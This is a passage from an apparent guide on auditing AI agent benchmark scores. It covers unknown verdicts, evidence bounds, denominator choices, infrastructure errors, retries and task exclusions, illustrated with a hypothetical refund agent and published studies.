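Only the wrong-card payment is a finding about the agent. The evaluator error, the interrupted run and the invalid record leave the verdict at "unknown" until someone deals with them. The auditor should write down the cause of each, because some causes are easy to fix. Seven of the shop's ten ungraded episodes got a verdict as soon as someone ran the code. A new run of the agent can replace an interrupted one in the sample, but it can't show what happened in the old episode.

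Whether a run counts as failed or interrupted depends on what caused it to stop. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) set rules for this in advance for *EnvOS*, a framework for testing agents in software that changes while they work. An agent that uses up its 48 actions without succeeding has failed. If the model's provider rejects the request before the agent has acted, the run doesn't count and they replace it with a new one. If their checker can't reach a verdict, they must repair the checker before discarding and replacing the run.

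An auditor should apply such rules before checking whether the agent succeeded. The code for the first EnvOS experiments tested for success first, so it never checked whether a successful episode was valid. Kadu and colleagues later found that checking validity first would have excluded 9 of 53 successes under at least one version of the validity check.

Invalid records can be hard to spot because the files may be intact. In *AgentEval*, Gao made 48 edited copies of the evidence from six episodes, for example by swapping in a different task specification or random seed. A check that compared only file fingerprints accepted 36 of the copies, because the edited files matched their updated fingerprints. A fuller check that also tested whether the task, the run and the evaluator's version belonged together accepted none.

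AuditKIT, the evaluation library by Arora and colleagues, distinguishes several of these cases. Its outcome checks return success, failure, unknown or error, and if the library can't read a judging model's reply, it records an error instead of a zero. For each imported episode, it labels each of nine parts of the record as observed, inferred or unavailable, so that a scorer doesn't treat a gap in the log as inaction.

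### Combining obligations when evidence is missing

For each obligation, the record may show that the agent met it, show that the agent broke it, or show neither. Since an episode succeeds only if the agent met every obligation, the verdict follows from a three-valued rule, which Gao states in much the same form:

$$v = \begin{cases} \text{pass} & \text{if the record shows that the agent met every obligation,} \\ \text{fail} & \text{if the record shows that the agent broke at least one,} \\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

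In the five refund episodes, the record shows the right order, amount and card, and a confirmation before the payment. Because of a fault in the saved files, it doesn't show whether the agent left everything else alone, so the verdict is "unknown". The same fault affects one of the episodes in which the agent paid before the customer had confirmed. That episode remains a fail because paying before confirmation is a failure whatever the agent did later.

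Scoring code can break this rule in two ways. Gao describes a component that could report "unknown" when one check was unresolved, even if another had already failed. The same software could also report a failure when a field was only missing. To measure the second problem, Gao took 192 retail episodes from τ-bench and hid the fields needed to verify a return of goods. The original checker marked all 192 as failures, although the agent had handled the return correctly in 187 of them. A version that first checked whether its evidence was complete marked all 192 "unknown".

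*OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026), which ran 42 models on up to 233 tasks each, deliberately treats missing support as a zero. When a judging model gave credit to a suspicious run, a second model from another family examined the evidence and changed the score to zero if it found no support. This removed 143 positive scores across 9,218 runs. Many of these zeros are probably right, since typical cases included empty outputs and missing required files, and a required file's absence from a complete record proves a violation. But if the file existed and the software failed to save it, the right verdict is "unknown". The procedure also examines only positive scores, so it can't correct a zero given because evidence was missing.

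### Why successes stay unresolved more often

One broken obligation is enough to prove failure, but proving success takes evidence on every obligation, so gaps in the record tend to leave more successes than failures unresolved. Suppose a task has five obligations, and the record has a 90% chance of containing the evidence on each one, independently of the others. If the agent met all five, the chance that the record contains enough evidence to confirm it is $0.9^5$, or about 59%. If the agent broke one, the chance that the record contains the evidence of failure is 90%. Real gaps are seldom independent, because one lost file can affect several obligations, but they still usually leave more successes than failures unresolved.

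Failures by omission are an exception. To show that an agent never told the customer the outcome, the auditor needs the whole conversation, because the agent might have done so in a missing message.

EnvOS has an extreme example from its early experiments, in which an agent had to book an appointment at a clinic. In many episodes, the clinic's location changed after the agent first saw it, and the agent had to book at the new location to succeed. Kadu and colleagues wrote a second scorer, separate from the original evaluator, to rebuild each verdict from the saved evidence. Of 78 counted episodes, the original evaluator had passed 46 and failed 32. The second scorer confirmed all 32 failures but left all 46 successes unresolved.

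The instructions allowed the agent to take the nearest later slot if the requested one wasn't available, but no episode's record listed the slots that were free at the time of booking. For the successes, the second scorer could therefore confirm that the clinic was right but not that the slot was. The missing list didn't matter for the failures, because the agent had booked the wrong clinic in 27 of them and had not made exactly one booking in the other 5.

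Kadu and colleagues tried to recover the taken slots from the pages the agents had opened. Dates and times appeared only on each appointment's own page, not in the list of appointments, and 78 of the 82 attempts opened just one of the four pages. The recovered evidence was incomplete for all 82. A more lenient method, which they adopted after seeing the data, supported the chosen slot in one success but could not confirm the whole verdict. In later experiments on insurance claims, where the saved data covered every obligation, the second scorer confirmed all 38 successes by the two Claude models tested.

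Anyone checking the 46 successes today has to rely on the original evaluator's judgment about the slot. That alone does not make the successes doubtful, because the original evaluator could use information from the running system, and the second scorer never contradicted it on any obligation.

### The evidence bound

An unknown verdict still limits what the score can be. Let $n_+$, $n_-$ and $n_?$ be the numbers of passes, fails and unknowns, and let $N = n_+ + n_- + n_?$. If $u$ of the unknown episodes really succeeded, the true success rate is

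$$p = \frac{n_+ + u}{N}, \qquad 0 \le u \le n_?.$$

Setting $u$ to its smallest and largest values gives the evidence bound:

$$\frac{n_+}{N} \;\le\; p \;\le\; \frac{n_+ + n_?}{N}.$$

For the shop, this is 54/100 to 62/100. The derivation requires that each unknown episode has a definite right answer that the record fails to show, and that the passes and fails are correct. It doesn't depend on why evidence is missing.

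The evidence bound shows how much the unknown outcomes in these 100 episodes could change the score. It has no probability attached, unlike a confidence interval, which accounts for how the score might vary between samples. A confidence interval narrows as the sample grows, but the evidence bound would still be 8 points wide with 10,000 episodes if 8% of outcomes were unknown. Complete records would reduce the bound to a single number, but that number would still vary from one sample of 100 refunds to the next. A prediction of how the agent will do on future requests has to allow for both kinds of uncertainty. With 100 episodes, sampling error adds about 10 points on either side of the bound, so a cautious range would run from about 44% to 72%.

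Bounds can also fail to rank two agents. If the refund agent has a rival with 58 passes, 40 fails and 2 unknowns on the same requests, the rival's bound runs from 58% to 60%, which lies inside the first agent's 54% to 62%. The first agent's lead could be anything from 4 points to −6. Agent $A$ is certainly ahead of agent $B$ only if

$$\frac{n_+^A}{N_A} > \frac{n_+^B + n_?^B}{N_B}.$$

Settling some of the unknowns may be enough to rank the two agents. If at most three of the first agent's eight unknowns are successes, it has at most 57 successes and the rival is ahead. If at least seven are, it has at least 61 and leads. Gaps on real leaderboards can be smaller still. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) found in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that neighbouring agents in the top ten of SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the errors in its tests. With gaps this small,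 a few unknown verdicts could leave neighbours unranked even if every other verdict were correct.

### Five benchmarks checked against their own records

In *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, Shanshan Gao and Liyi Zhou (2026) calculated evidence bounds for five public benchmarks. They examined what they could prove from the stored files, without changing the tasks, agents, environments or native evaluators.

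For each case, they use the benchmark's own definition of success to write a checklist of what the stored files would have to show, then compare it with the completed record. They label the record "Evidence Pass" if the files support the benchmark's claim, "Evidence Fail" if the files contradict it, and "Unknown" if the files don't settle the matter. The bound follows from the totals for these three labels over a fixed set of completed records.

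| Benchmark | Kind of task | Native score | Evidence bound | Unknown | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Phone apps | 61.0% | 15.9% to 65.9% | 50.0% | 2 |
| AgentDojo | Tool use under attack | 80.7% | 63.7% to 80.3% | 16.7% | 4 |
| τ³-retail | Customer service | 77.0% | 70.7% to 71.0% | 0.3% | 24 |
| MiniWoB | Short web tasks | 40.0% | 39.3% to 39.3% | 0.0% | 2 |
| AppWorld | Everyday apps | 73.3% | 73.3% to 73.3% | 0.0% | 0 |

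AndroidWorld's bound is 50 points wide because many records lack the phone's state after the agent finished. The native score lies inside the bound, so it may well be right. AndroidWorld's evaluator may have read the phone's state while the phone was still running, but nobody can now repeat that check. To limit costs, Gao and Zhou used only 41 AndroidWorld tasks, so the result doesn't describe the whole benchmark.

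On τ³-retail, almost every record has enough evidence for a verdict, but the native score is 6 points above the top of the bound. Gao and Zhou found that the benchmark could accept episodes in which a required action had failed or the final state was inconsistent. Saving more data wouldn't help, because the verdicts themselves are wrong. AgentDojo has both problems. Many records lack the final state, some checks leave out requirements in the task text, and the native score is slightly above the bound.

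The percentages also show that the missing evidence mostly affected apparent successes on AndroidWorld and AgentDojo, as in EnvOS. The AndroidWorld figures fit 82 records (two agents on 41 tasks), with 50 native passes, 13 evidence passes and 41 unknowns. If a conflict means that the evidence contradicts the native verdict, at most 2 native passes were contradicted, so at least $50 - 13 - 2 = 35$ of the 41 unknowns were native passes. The AgentDojo figures fit 300 records, and the same calculation gives at least 47 native passes among its 50 unknowns.

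AppWorld's score didn't change, which is good evidence that its records are thorough. It is weaker evidence that AppWorld's passes are correct, because each checklist tests the benchmark's own definition of success. AppWorld's evaluator can miss an unwanted repeated write, as described earlier, and a checklist that follows the same definition may miss it too. Gao and Zhou note that stricter checks still expose blind spots in AppWorld. An evidence pass also doesn't show where the success came from, which Luo and Peng treat as a separate question.

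### When the task leaves the outcome open

Verdicts can be unknown for reasons other than missing data. Gao's *AgentEval* includes 32 runs in small simulated workplaces, where agents resolve support tickets, issue refunds or create documents. Before creating a document, the agent may have to ask the owner a question and wait for a reply. In 8 of the 32 runs, Gao arranged for no reply to arrive.

Two of those 8 runs stopped because the agent reused a request key with different contents, which the system rejected as a conflict. Gao reported them separately and did not replace them. For the other 30 runs, a check of the goal alone and a check of every obligation gave these verdicts.

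| Check | Pass | Fail | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 23 | 7 | 0 |
| All obligations | 23 | 2 | 5 |

In the five disputed runs, the agent asked its question and received no reply. The goal-only check failed these runs because the document task was not completed correctly. Under the full contract, whether the agent must create the document depends on the owner's reply, and the contract doesn't define what the agent should produce without one. The goal-only verdicts would penalise an agent for waiting as instructed.

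The evidence bound formula gives 23/30 to 28/30, or 76.7% to 93.3%. Gao warns against reading this as a range for the true success rate, because the derivation assumes that each unknown episode has a definite right answer. Here the record may be complete but the rule is unfinished, so the range only shows how many verdicts are open.

This kind of unknown is often easier to settle than missing data, because the task's owner can decide what an agent should do if nobody answers. If the rule is to ask and then leave the documents alone, the auditor can apply it to the five saved records and pass any agent that followed it. The rule should also go into the agent's instructions before the next test.

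### What happens if the unknowns are left out

A common shortcut is to drop the unknown episodes and divide the passes by the total of passes and fails. For the shop this gives 54/92, or 58.7%, which falls between 54% and 62%. Whether this is a reasonable estimate depends on how often the unknown episodes succeeded.

Write $d = n_+/(n_+ + n_-)$ for the success rate among decided episodes, $\kappa = (n_+ + n_-)/N$ for the share that are decided, and $s$ for the unknown success rate among the rest. Then $p = \kappa d + (1-\kappa)s$, and the error from dropping the unknowns is

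$$d - p = (1-\kappa)(d - s).$$

The error is zero only if every episode has a verdict or if the undecided episodes succeeded at the same rate as the decided ones. When evidence goes missing at random, the two rates should be similar. Gao tested this case by hiding one field in 96 of the 192 retail episodes, chosen at random. Of the 96 that remained decidable, 92 (95.8%) succeeded. The true rate for all 192 was 97.4%, so dropping the hidden half lowered the estimate by only 1.6 percentage points. The evidence bound, which doesn't depend on the gaps being random, ran from 47.9% to 97.9%.

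Records are rarely missing at random, because what an agent does often affects what the software saves. An agent that keeps talking after a refund is more likely to outlast the shop's database snapshot, and one that sends malformed requests may crash the logging software. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60 of 100 episodes, and in 20 of its 40 failures it jams the system and leaves no usable record. Dropping those 20 episodes raises its score from 60% to 75% (60/80). If a developer then fixes the agent so that these failures no longer damage the logs, its score will fall back to 60% even though the agent has improved.

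In EnvOS, the same shortcut would give an absurd success rate of 0%, because the second scorer decided 32 of the 78 episodes and all 32 were failures. The original evaluator's success rate was 59%. The 78 episodes combine several models and conditions, so neither figure is any one agent's score. The bound on the success rate runs from 0% to 59%, which is correct but too wide to be informative.

A second case from EnvOS shows the opposite error. In one group of episodes, the application displayed the clinic's current location just before the agent confirmed its booking, and Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 6 of 10. The original rules required evidence that the model had opened the screenshot showing the location. In three of the four failures, it had read the page's text but hadn't opened the image. Removing those three raises the success rate from 60% (6/10) to 86% (6/7), and a stricter reading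 of the rule gives 6/6. Kadu and colleagues observe that opening the screenshot was the agent's own behaviour, so a rule that depends on it can remove episodes the experiment was meant to study.

AuditKIT leaves unknown results out of its averages but reports how many there were, and it gives the success rate both over all cases and over decided cases. A reader can work out the bound from these figures. Its method for repeated attempts at the same task is less careful. The headline result is the majority verdict among the decided attempts, so one failure and four unknowns are reported as a failure. Excluding whole runs before scoring raises the same problem on a larger scale.

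### What a wide bound is good for

A score of "somewhere between 15.9% and 65.9%" is of little use for ranking agents. But if 61.0% is published without mentioning that the saved evidence confirms only about a quarter of the records behind it, readers will trust comparisons that nobody can check. Readers who trust AndroidWorld's evaluator where the files don't settle the outcome can still use a figure close to 61%, and they will know how much of it depends on that trust.

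Even a fairly wide bound can be enough for a practical decision. If the shop requires a success rate of at least 50% to deploy the agent, the lower end of 54% meets that requirement for these 100 requests, and the shop doesn't need to investigate the eight unknowns. If it requires 65%, the agent falls short however the unknowns turn out. The unknowns affect the decision only if the threshold is above 54% and no higher than 62%.

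When an unsettled outcome does matter, someone may be able to find the evidence to settle it. *Asset4D-Bench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can rebuild editable 3D scenes, first published intervals for four scores it couldn't fully determine. A later examination of saved and recovered scenes replaced each interval with a single number.

| Original interval | Score after further examination |
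|---|---|
| 7.98 to 49.64 | 7.98 |
| 77.05 to 89.55 | 77.05 |
| 19.35 to 44.35 | 19.35 |
| 20.00 to 28.33 | 20.00 |

All four scores ended at the bottom of their intervals, so reporting the midpoints would have overstated them by 4 to 21 points. Two of the four are less certain because they relied on scenes that had to be repaired or converted first. Most of the unknowns in AndroidWorld and AgentDojo were native passes, and the original evaluator had passed all of those in EnvOS, so it would be a mistake to assume that unknowns are usually failures. An auditor who wants a single number has to investigate the unknown episodes or state the assumption used to produce it.

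Better records are the more reliable remedy, and they often take little extra work if somebody plans them before the run. EnvOS already took snapshots of the system at two points in each episode, and adding that day's appointments to them would have supplied the missing slots. Kadu and colleagues would now have to run the agents again to get that data. Screenshots can matter as much. When Dong and colleagues removed them from the records of computer-use agents, one judging model changed 12 verdicts and another changed 13, and each detected about half as many of the evaluator's false fails as before.

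An auditor can decide what to save by working out what evidence would prove that the agent met each obligation on the list. For the shop's rule that nothing else may change, that evidence is a copy of the database taken after the conversation closes and every tool call up to that point. If the shop had saved both, the auditor could have settled all five new unknowns.

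## Denominators and the rules that turn verdicts into a score

The shop now has 54 passes, 38 fails and 8 unknowns. To publish a percentage, it has to decide which episodes to count in the denominator. Two teams with the same verdicts can publish different scores if they choose different denominators.

### Six possible denominators

An episode can drop out at several points between the task list and the final verdict. A tester may never launch it, an outage may cut it off, or the evaluator may fail to run. Each loss reduces the number of episodes in the denominator.

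| Set | Refund requests | Question that the success rate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 100 | How much of the benchmark can the agent do? |
| Episodes assigned | 100 | How often does work given to the whole system succeed, whatever goes wrong? |
| Episodes started | 100 | How often does the agent succeed once it is running? |
| Episodes finished | 97 | How often does it succeed when nothing cuts it off? |
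| Episodes graded | 90 at first, 97 after re-scoring | How often does it succeed when the evaluator runs? |
| Episodes decided | 92 | How often does it succeed when the record settles the outcome? |

The shop ran one episode per task, so the first two rows are equal. The count of 97 finished episodes excludes the three whose records end early, because nobody can tell whether the agent completed them.

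The shop published 60/100, or 60%. Leaving out the ten ungraded episodes, on the grounds that the evaluator never examined them, would have given 60/90, or 66.7%. That would have overstated the success rate, because the original 60 passes included false ones and only 4 of the 7 ungraded episodes that the auditor could later grade were passes. After the audit, the success rate among decided episodes is 54/92, or 58.7%, and the evidence bound over all 100 runs is 54% to 62%.

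Corrected verdicts and a changed denominator both contribute to the difference between 66.7% and 58.7%. With the audited verdicts held fixed, the 54 confirmed successes are 54% of the assigned episodes, 55.7% of the finished ones and 58.7% of the decided ones, so the denominator alone can move the score by almost 5 points. If the shop wants to know how often its customers got the right outcome, it has to divide by all 100 and accept the bound instead of an exact rate.

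### A table that accounts for every episode

Readers can calculate all of these scores themselves if the shop publishes a flow table showing where every episode started and ended up.

| Native result | Episodes | Pass after audit | Fail after audit | Unknown after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 60 | 45 | 10 | 5 |
| Fail | 30 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| Never graded, stored as a fail | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
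| Total | 100 | 54 | 38 | 8 |

An auditor should require such a table with any score. Most evaluations would also need rows for removed tasks, replaced runs and episodes that never started. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask for named categories of failure, with a count and the relevant tasks for each, rather than a paragraph about typical mistakes.

Evaluation software rarely provides this information. Masters and colleagues read the code of 50 public repositories that calculate scores for agents and language models, and none showed the number of failed or skipped runs beside the headline score. Eleven included these runs in the score, for example as ordinary zeros, 31 dropped them without a visible count, and 9 logged them elsewhere. (These add up to 51 because one repository treats two kinds of test differently.) The audit didn't measure how often runs fail, so it can't show how wrong the published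 scores are.

The same fault can have different effects in different programs. Masters and colleagues traced what would happen if the container, the isolated environment in which the code runs, timed out halfway through a SWE-bench test. The official software would count the episode as a failure. Two popular agent programs would leave it out of the submission, which shrinks the denominator by one. A training library might retry it and record a success.

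They also recalculated a real comparison between two public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, which used the same version of GPT-4o in different scaffolds, SWE-agent and Agentless. SWE-agent submitted no repair for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if a missing repair counts as a failure, and by 13.3 points if only submitted repairs count. The 15.6-point lead fits a claim about how many bugs each system fixes, while the 13.3-point lead fits a claim about the quality of the repairs it submits. Counting only submitted repairs is a poor basis for a ranking because an agent can raise its score by submitting nothing for hard tasks. *InfraDev* (2026), a benchmark of work on AI infrastructure, gives missing and empty repairs a zero for this reason. It excludes faults in its own software and counts them separately.

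### Infrastructure errors and failures the agent caused

If the tester's server crashes, that shouldn't count against the agent unless the agent caused the crash. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents make programs run faster, excludes runs that an outside service or a cancellation interrupted. It still counts runs in which the agent uses up all the memory and the system kills its program.

Sorting failures by cause takes judgement, so *InfraBench* (2026) sorts them mainly by when they occur. If the environment fails to start, the testers try again without recording a score. Once the agent can act, the attempt counts whatever goes wrong, even if the network connection breaks, so an agent can't get a second attempt by wrecking its environment. If the environment is too damaged for the evaluator to run, the attempt gets a zero. This rule is easy to apply and hard to exploit, but it penalizes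 the agent for any outage after the start. With 12 tasks and three attempts at each, one such outage could lower a simple average by almost 3 points.

*TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line work, reports one pass rate over all tasks and another that excludes tasks where the testing software failed before the agent could begin. These errors affected between 2.5% and 5.5% of tasks, depending on the model. If two models each passed 60% of all tasks, but one had the lowest error rate and the other the highest, their second pass rates would be 61.5% and 63.5%. The 2-point gap might be real, or the errors might have removed harder tasks for one model than for the other. A comparison should therefore use only the tasks that every agent was able to attempt.

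Counting errors as failures can be harmless in a comparison if the errors affect every agent equally. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) counts all errors as failures and lists them. On an older version of Terminal-Bench, the same five tests timed out for both the proposed agent and its rival, which lowered both scores but didn't change the difference between them. Other time-outs affected only the proposed agent and lowered its score relative to its rival's.

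Running out of memory is harder to classify because the tester sets the limit and the agent decides how much to use. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) gives the best measurements of how resource limits affect scores. The company ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same scaffold and six resource settings. At the strictest setting, the system killed any container that exceeded the recommended resources, and 5.8% of tasks ended in infrastructure errors. With no limit, the error rate was 0.5% and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

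When Anthropic tripled the allowance, errors fell to 2.1%, but the change in the success rate was small enough to be chance. Most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. As the allowance rose further, errors fell by another 1.6 points, while success rose by almost 4 points because agents could now use approaches that needed more memory.

Dropping every crashed run would therefore have overstated the model's ability under strict limits. If an agent passes 55 of 100 tasks and crashes on 6 that it would have failed, leaving those 6 out raises its score from 55% to 58.5%. Removing the limit instead would change the test. On one task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-analysis packages and run out of memory before writing any code, while others do the mathematics using only the language itself. If the memory limit is part of the task, running out of memory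 is a real failure. If the claim is about what a model can do with adequate hardware, the tester should raise the limit and run the task again.

The effect also depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems, five times the memory raised Anthropic's scores by only 1.54 points. The company advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups.

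An auditor should exclude a run from the denominator only when a log shows that the cause lay outside the agent's control. The three shop runs with truncated records don't meet this condition, because the server may have failed on its own or the agent may have overloaded it. They stay in the denominator as unknowns.

### Time limits

Benchmarks usually count a timeout as a failure. *TerminalWorld* and *Group of Skills* (2026), a study of how agents find stored instructions, both do this, though *Group of Skills* excludes outages. This is reasonable if the deadline is part of the task. The evaluator should still examine what the agent left behind, as *InfraBench* does, because the agent may have finished the work without stopping. Whether that counts as a pass depends on whether the task required the agent to stop in time.

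A time limit also makes the score partly a measure of speed. Buchanan and colleagues found that time-outs caused more than half of the failures on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and up to about 68% with some scaffolds. Under the default limit, two scaffolds running GPT 5.4 were 20 points apart, and a longer limit closed the gap. With GPT 5.4 mini, the longer limit reduced the gap from 30 points to 5. The original scores support a claim about which scaffold solves more tasks in the time allowed, but they are weak evidence about which one can solve more tasks given enough time.

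The agent doesn't fully control its speed either. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because its models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, though it hasn't measured this formally.

The better way to measure ability without a deadline is to extend the time limit until agents rarely reach it. Dropping the time-outs would skew the sample toward easier tasks, because agents tend to run out of time on hard ones. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench gives every task eight hours, and the strongest models now seldom or never run out of time.

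### Retries that replace failed runs

If a run fails because of an outage, the tester can run it again. But a retry that follows any error gives an unreliable agent extra chances. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, ends in an error with probability $e$ and otherwise fails normally. If the software retries after each error, up to $k$ attempts in total, and reports the last one, the chance of a success is

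$$p\,(1 + e + e^2 + \dots + e^{k-1}) = p\,\frac{1-e^k}{1-e}.$$

As $k$ grows, this approaches $p/(1-e)$, which is also the success rate after dropping every errored attempt. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time and crashes 20% of the time would score 75% with five attempts. That figure is right if the crashes come from a faulty server unrelated to the agent's work, but if the agent causes them, its success rate is 60%.

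*No Task Fails Every Time* found that its testing software retried a whole episode up to five times after any error and kept only the last attempt. The study calls this hidden resampling and limited the software to one attempt.

When the fault really is external, rerunning the task is better than excluding it because the task stays in the set. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) does this carefully. If the test set-up rather than the agent decided the outcome, the testers repeat the task on a clean account and count only the new run. They record both runs side by side, so readers can check whether the original deserved to be thrown out.

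The same study has a less neutral rule for mistakes by the simulated user. An audit found that 11% of this user's decisions were wrong. The study excludes a run only if a wrong answer could have changed a criterion that the run failed, so a run that passed because of a wrong answer stays in. Since this rule removes failures but never successes, it can only raise the success rate. Excluding every run in which a wrong answer could have changed the result, pass or fail, would avoid this bias.

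The tester also must not choose between runs after seeing their scores. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 episodes on SWE-bench Verified and found that a single run's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Someone who reran the whole benchmark after a disappointing result and kept the better score could gain several points by chance.

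Retrying a single step inside an episode needs its own rule. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of tool-using agents, allows a limited number of retries after connection errors but never automatically repeats an action with real consequences. In the shop example, repeating a refund call after a lost connection might pay the customer twice.

### Tasks missing from the benchmark

A tester can also shrink the denominator by removing whole tasks. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1, it left out 23 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because their solutions couldn't run on its systems. *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* lists the 23 and gives both results, 54.6% without them and 52.1% if all 23 count as failures. *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on a fixed subset of 477 problems. Its score on all 500 would be between about 71.5% and 76.1%, depending on how many of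 the missing 23 it could solve.

This is a fairly good reason to exclude a task, since it doesn't depend on how the model performed. Excluding tasks this way also works for comparisons between OpenAI's models if they use the same subset. Comparisons between companies are less reliable. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that Anthropic used 489 problems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. Epoch AI uses 484.

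Epoch AI also estimated that leaving out the 16 problems it excluded would change GPT-5 Mini's public score from 59.9% to 59.8%. The difference would be at most 3.2 points, for a model that solved every other problem and none of the 16. That case is unlikely, since at least one run in a public set of results had solved 11 of them. The effect was therefore probably small when models scored around 60%, but the same exclusions matter more as scores approach 100%. By September 2026 the best result on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard was 97%, so the share of problems that OpenAI left out (4.6%) was larger than the share that the best model still failed (3%).

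Removing tasks after seeing the results needs more justification. In version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers removed eight tasks: two because all the latest models solved them every time, two because models refused them, two because their solutions were public, and two because of unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

Removing a task that everyone solves lowers every score slightly but doesn't change the ranking, since each agent loses the same number of successes. Removing tasks because models refused them can change the ranking, since it helps the models that refused and takes successes away from any that completed them. Leaving out refused tasks is reasonable for a measure of technical skill, but a claim about how often a model completes the work it receives should include them. In either case, the maintainers can recalculate old scores on the remaining tasks so that readers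 don't mistake the effect of removing tasks for a change in the agents.

In the worst case, the tester runs only some of the tasks and doesn't say so, which Moghadasi and Ghaderi call silent subsetting. They suspect the usual motive is cost, since running an agent on all 2,294 tasks of the original SWE-bench costs thousands of dollars per model. Using a sample is a sensible way to save money, as long as the tester reports its size and how they chose it.

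### Averages over tasks and over episodes

When an agent attempts each task several times, there are two ways to average. If task $t$ has $n_t$ episodes and $s_t$ successes, and there are $T$ tasks, then

$$\text{average over episodes} = \frac{\sum_t s_t}{\sum_t n_t}, \qquad \text{average over tasks} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \frac{s_t}{n_t}.$$

The average over episodes equals the average over tasks if every task has the same number of episodes, but exclusions can make those numbers unequal. Suppose an agent attempts an easy task and a hard task ten times each, and succeeds 9 times on the easy one and 2 times on the hard one. Both averages are 55%. An outage then destroys half of the hard task's records, leaving 1 success in 5. The average over tasks is still 55%, but the average over episodes rises to 10/15, or 66.7%, because the easy task now has twice the weight of the hard one.

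The average over tasks is therefore the safer choice for a benchmark whose designers meant every task to count equally. The average over episodes is better if the episodes are a fair sample of real work. If the shop drew its 100 requests at random from a month of customer messages, common kinds of request should count for more than rare ones.

Benchmark designers may also choose to average over categories. According to Masters and colleagues, BFCL weights its five categories at 10, 10, 10, 30 and 40, so a task's influence on the score depends on the size and weight of its category.

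### Success among episodes that reached some stage

Some scores include only the episodes that got far enough. The overall success rate is the product of two rates:

$$\Pr[\text{success}] = \Pr[\text{reached the stage}] \times \Pr[\text{success} \mid \text{reached the stage}].$$

Suppose one shopping agent reaches the checkout in 90 of 100 episodes and buys the right item in 72. Another reaches it in 40 of 100 and buys the right item in 36. If we count only the episodes that reach the checkout, the second agent scores 90% and the first scores 80%, but the second makes half as many correct purchases. It may also have reached the checkout only for the easy orders.

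OpenAI's code for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, includes a score of this kind called accuracy given attempted, which divides correct answers by all correct and incorrect answers. A model that answers 10 of 100 questions and gets 9 right scores 90%. The score can help someone decide how far to trust the answers a model gives, as long as the share of questions it attempted is reported too, but it can't support a claim about how much the model knows. Masters and colleagues point out that when a judging model's reply is unreadable, the code labels the question "not attempted", so a fault in the grading removes the question from the denominator.

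A rate calculated only over episodes that reached a stage is most useful for finding where an agent fails. The first shopping agent's developer should work on the checkout, and the second agent's developer should find out why that agent so rarely reaches it.

### A stricter definition of a pass

Changing what counts as a pass can move a score further than changing the denominator. Masters and colleagues show this with saved submissions to MLE-bench, in which agents enter past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. 34.2% of submissions pass if they only have to beat the median competitor, but 13.3% pass if they have to earn a gold medal. The median threshold suits a claim about matching an ordinary competitor, while a claim about matching the best calls for the gold-medal threshold.

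On τ-bench, the choice between checking the final database and checking whether the agent's tool calls matched the reference moved scores on the same episodes by up to 16.9 points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Matching calls to the reference wrongly fails agents that complete the task another way, so the database check is better justified unless the task prescribes the calls. By contrast, on HumanEval and GPQA, two tests in which a model gives a single answer, different scoring programs changed the results by only 0.6 and 1.0 points.

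### Choosing the rule before the results are in

The main decision is whether to count every assigned episode or exclude those that failed for reasons outside the agent's control. Counting every episode means nobody has to decide whose fault a failure was, and no agent can gain by producing runs that testers throw away. It also measures what a customer experiences, whichever component broke. But the score then depends on the tester's equipment, so an agent tested during an outage would look worse than an equally good one tested the day after.

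Counting excluded episodes as failures lowers the score by no more than their share of the total. In the additional experiments in *From Evidence to Action*, 2,062 of 2,073 planned episodes had a score, so counting the other 11 as failures would lower the overall success rate by at most about half a percentage point. If a tenth of the episodes were missing, the rate could fall by up to 10 percentage points.

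For most purposes, the best headline figure is the number of successes divided by the number of assigned episodes, after the tester reruns any that a documented outside fault interrupted. An episode that can't be rerun stays in the denominator as an unknown and widens the bound. If a fault stops every agent from attempting a task, the tester should remove that task for all of them. The tester can also report the success rate among scored episodes for readers who want to separate the agent's performance from the effects of equipment faults.

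The tester should write these rules down before seeing any results, because almost every exclusion sounds reasonable afterwards. If the shop had required 65% to deploy its agent, the published 60% would have fallen short, but leaving out the ungraded episodes would have raised it to 66.7%. Someone who wanted to deploy the agent could have argued for that exclusion in good faith.

No rule written in advance will cover every fault. When an unexpected fault appears, the tester can amend the rule, provided that the change applies to every agent and the published results still include the score under the old rule. It also helps if the person who decides on an exclusion sees the error log but not the verdict.

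For its next test, the shop could write rules to count every assigned request, treat any conversation over 20 turns as a fail, and rerun a request once if the server's log shows an outage that the agent did not cause. It would keep the records of both runs but count only the second, even if the first looked like a success.

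## Estimating the evaluator's error rate and correcting the score

The shop's auditor could review every episode because there were only 100. With thousands of episodes, people can review only a sample, and the auditor has to use it to estimate how often the evaluator is wrong. The auditor can then use that estimate to correct the agent's score and, under an assumption that often fails, the scores of other agents.

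### Drawing the sample

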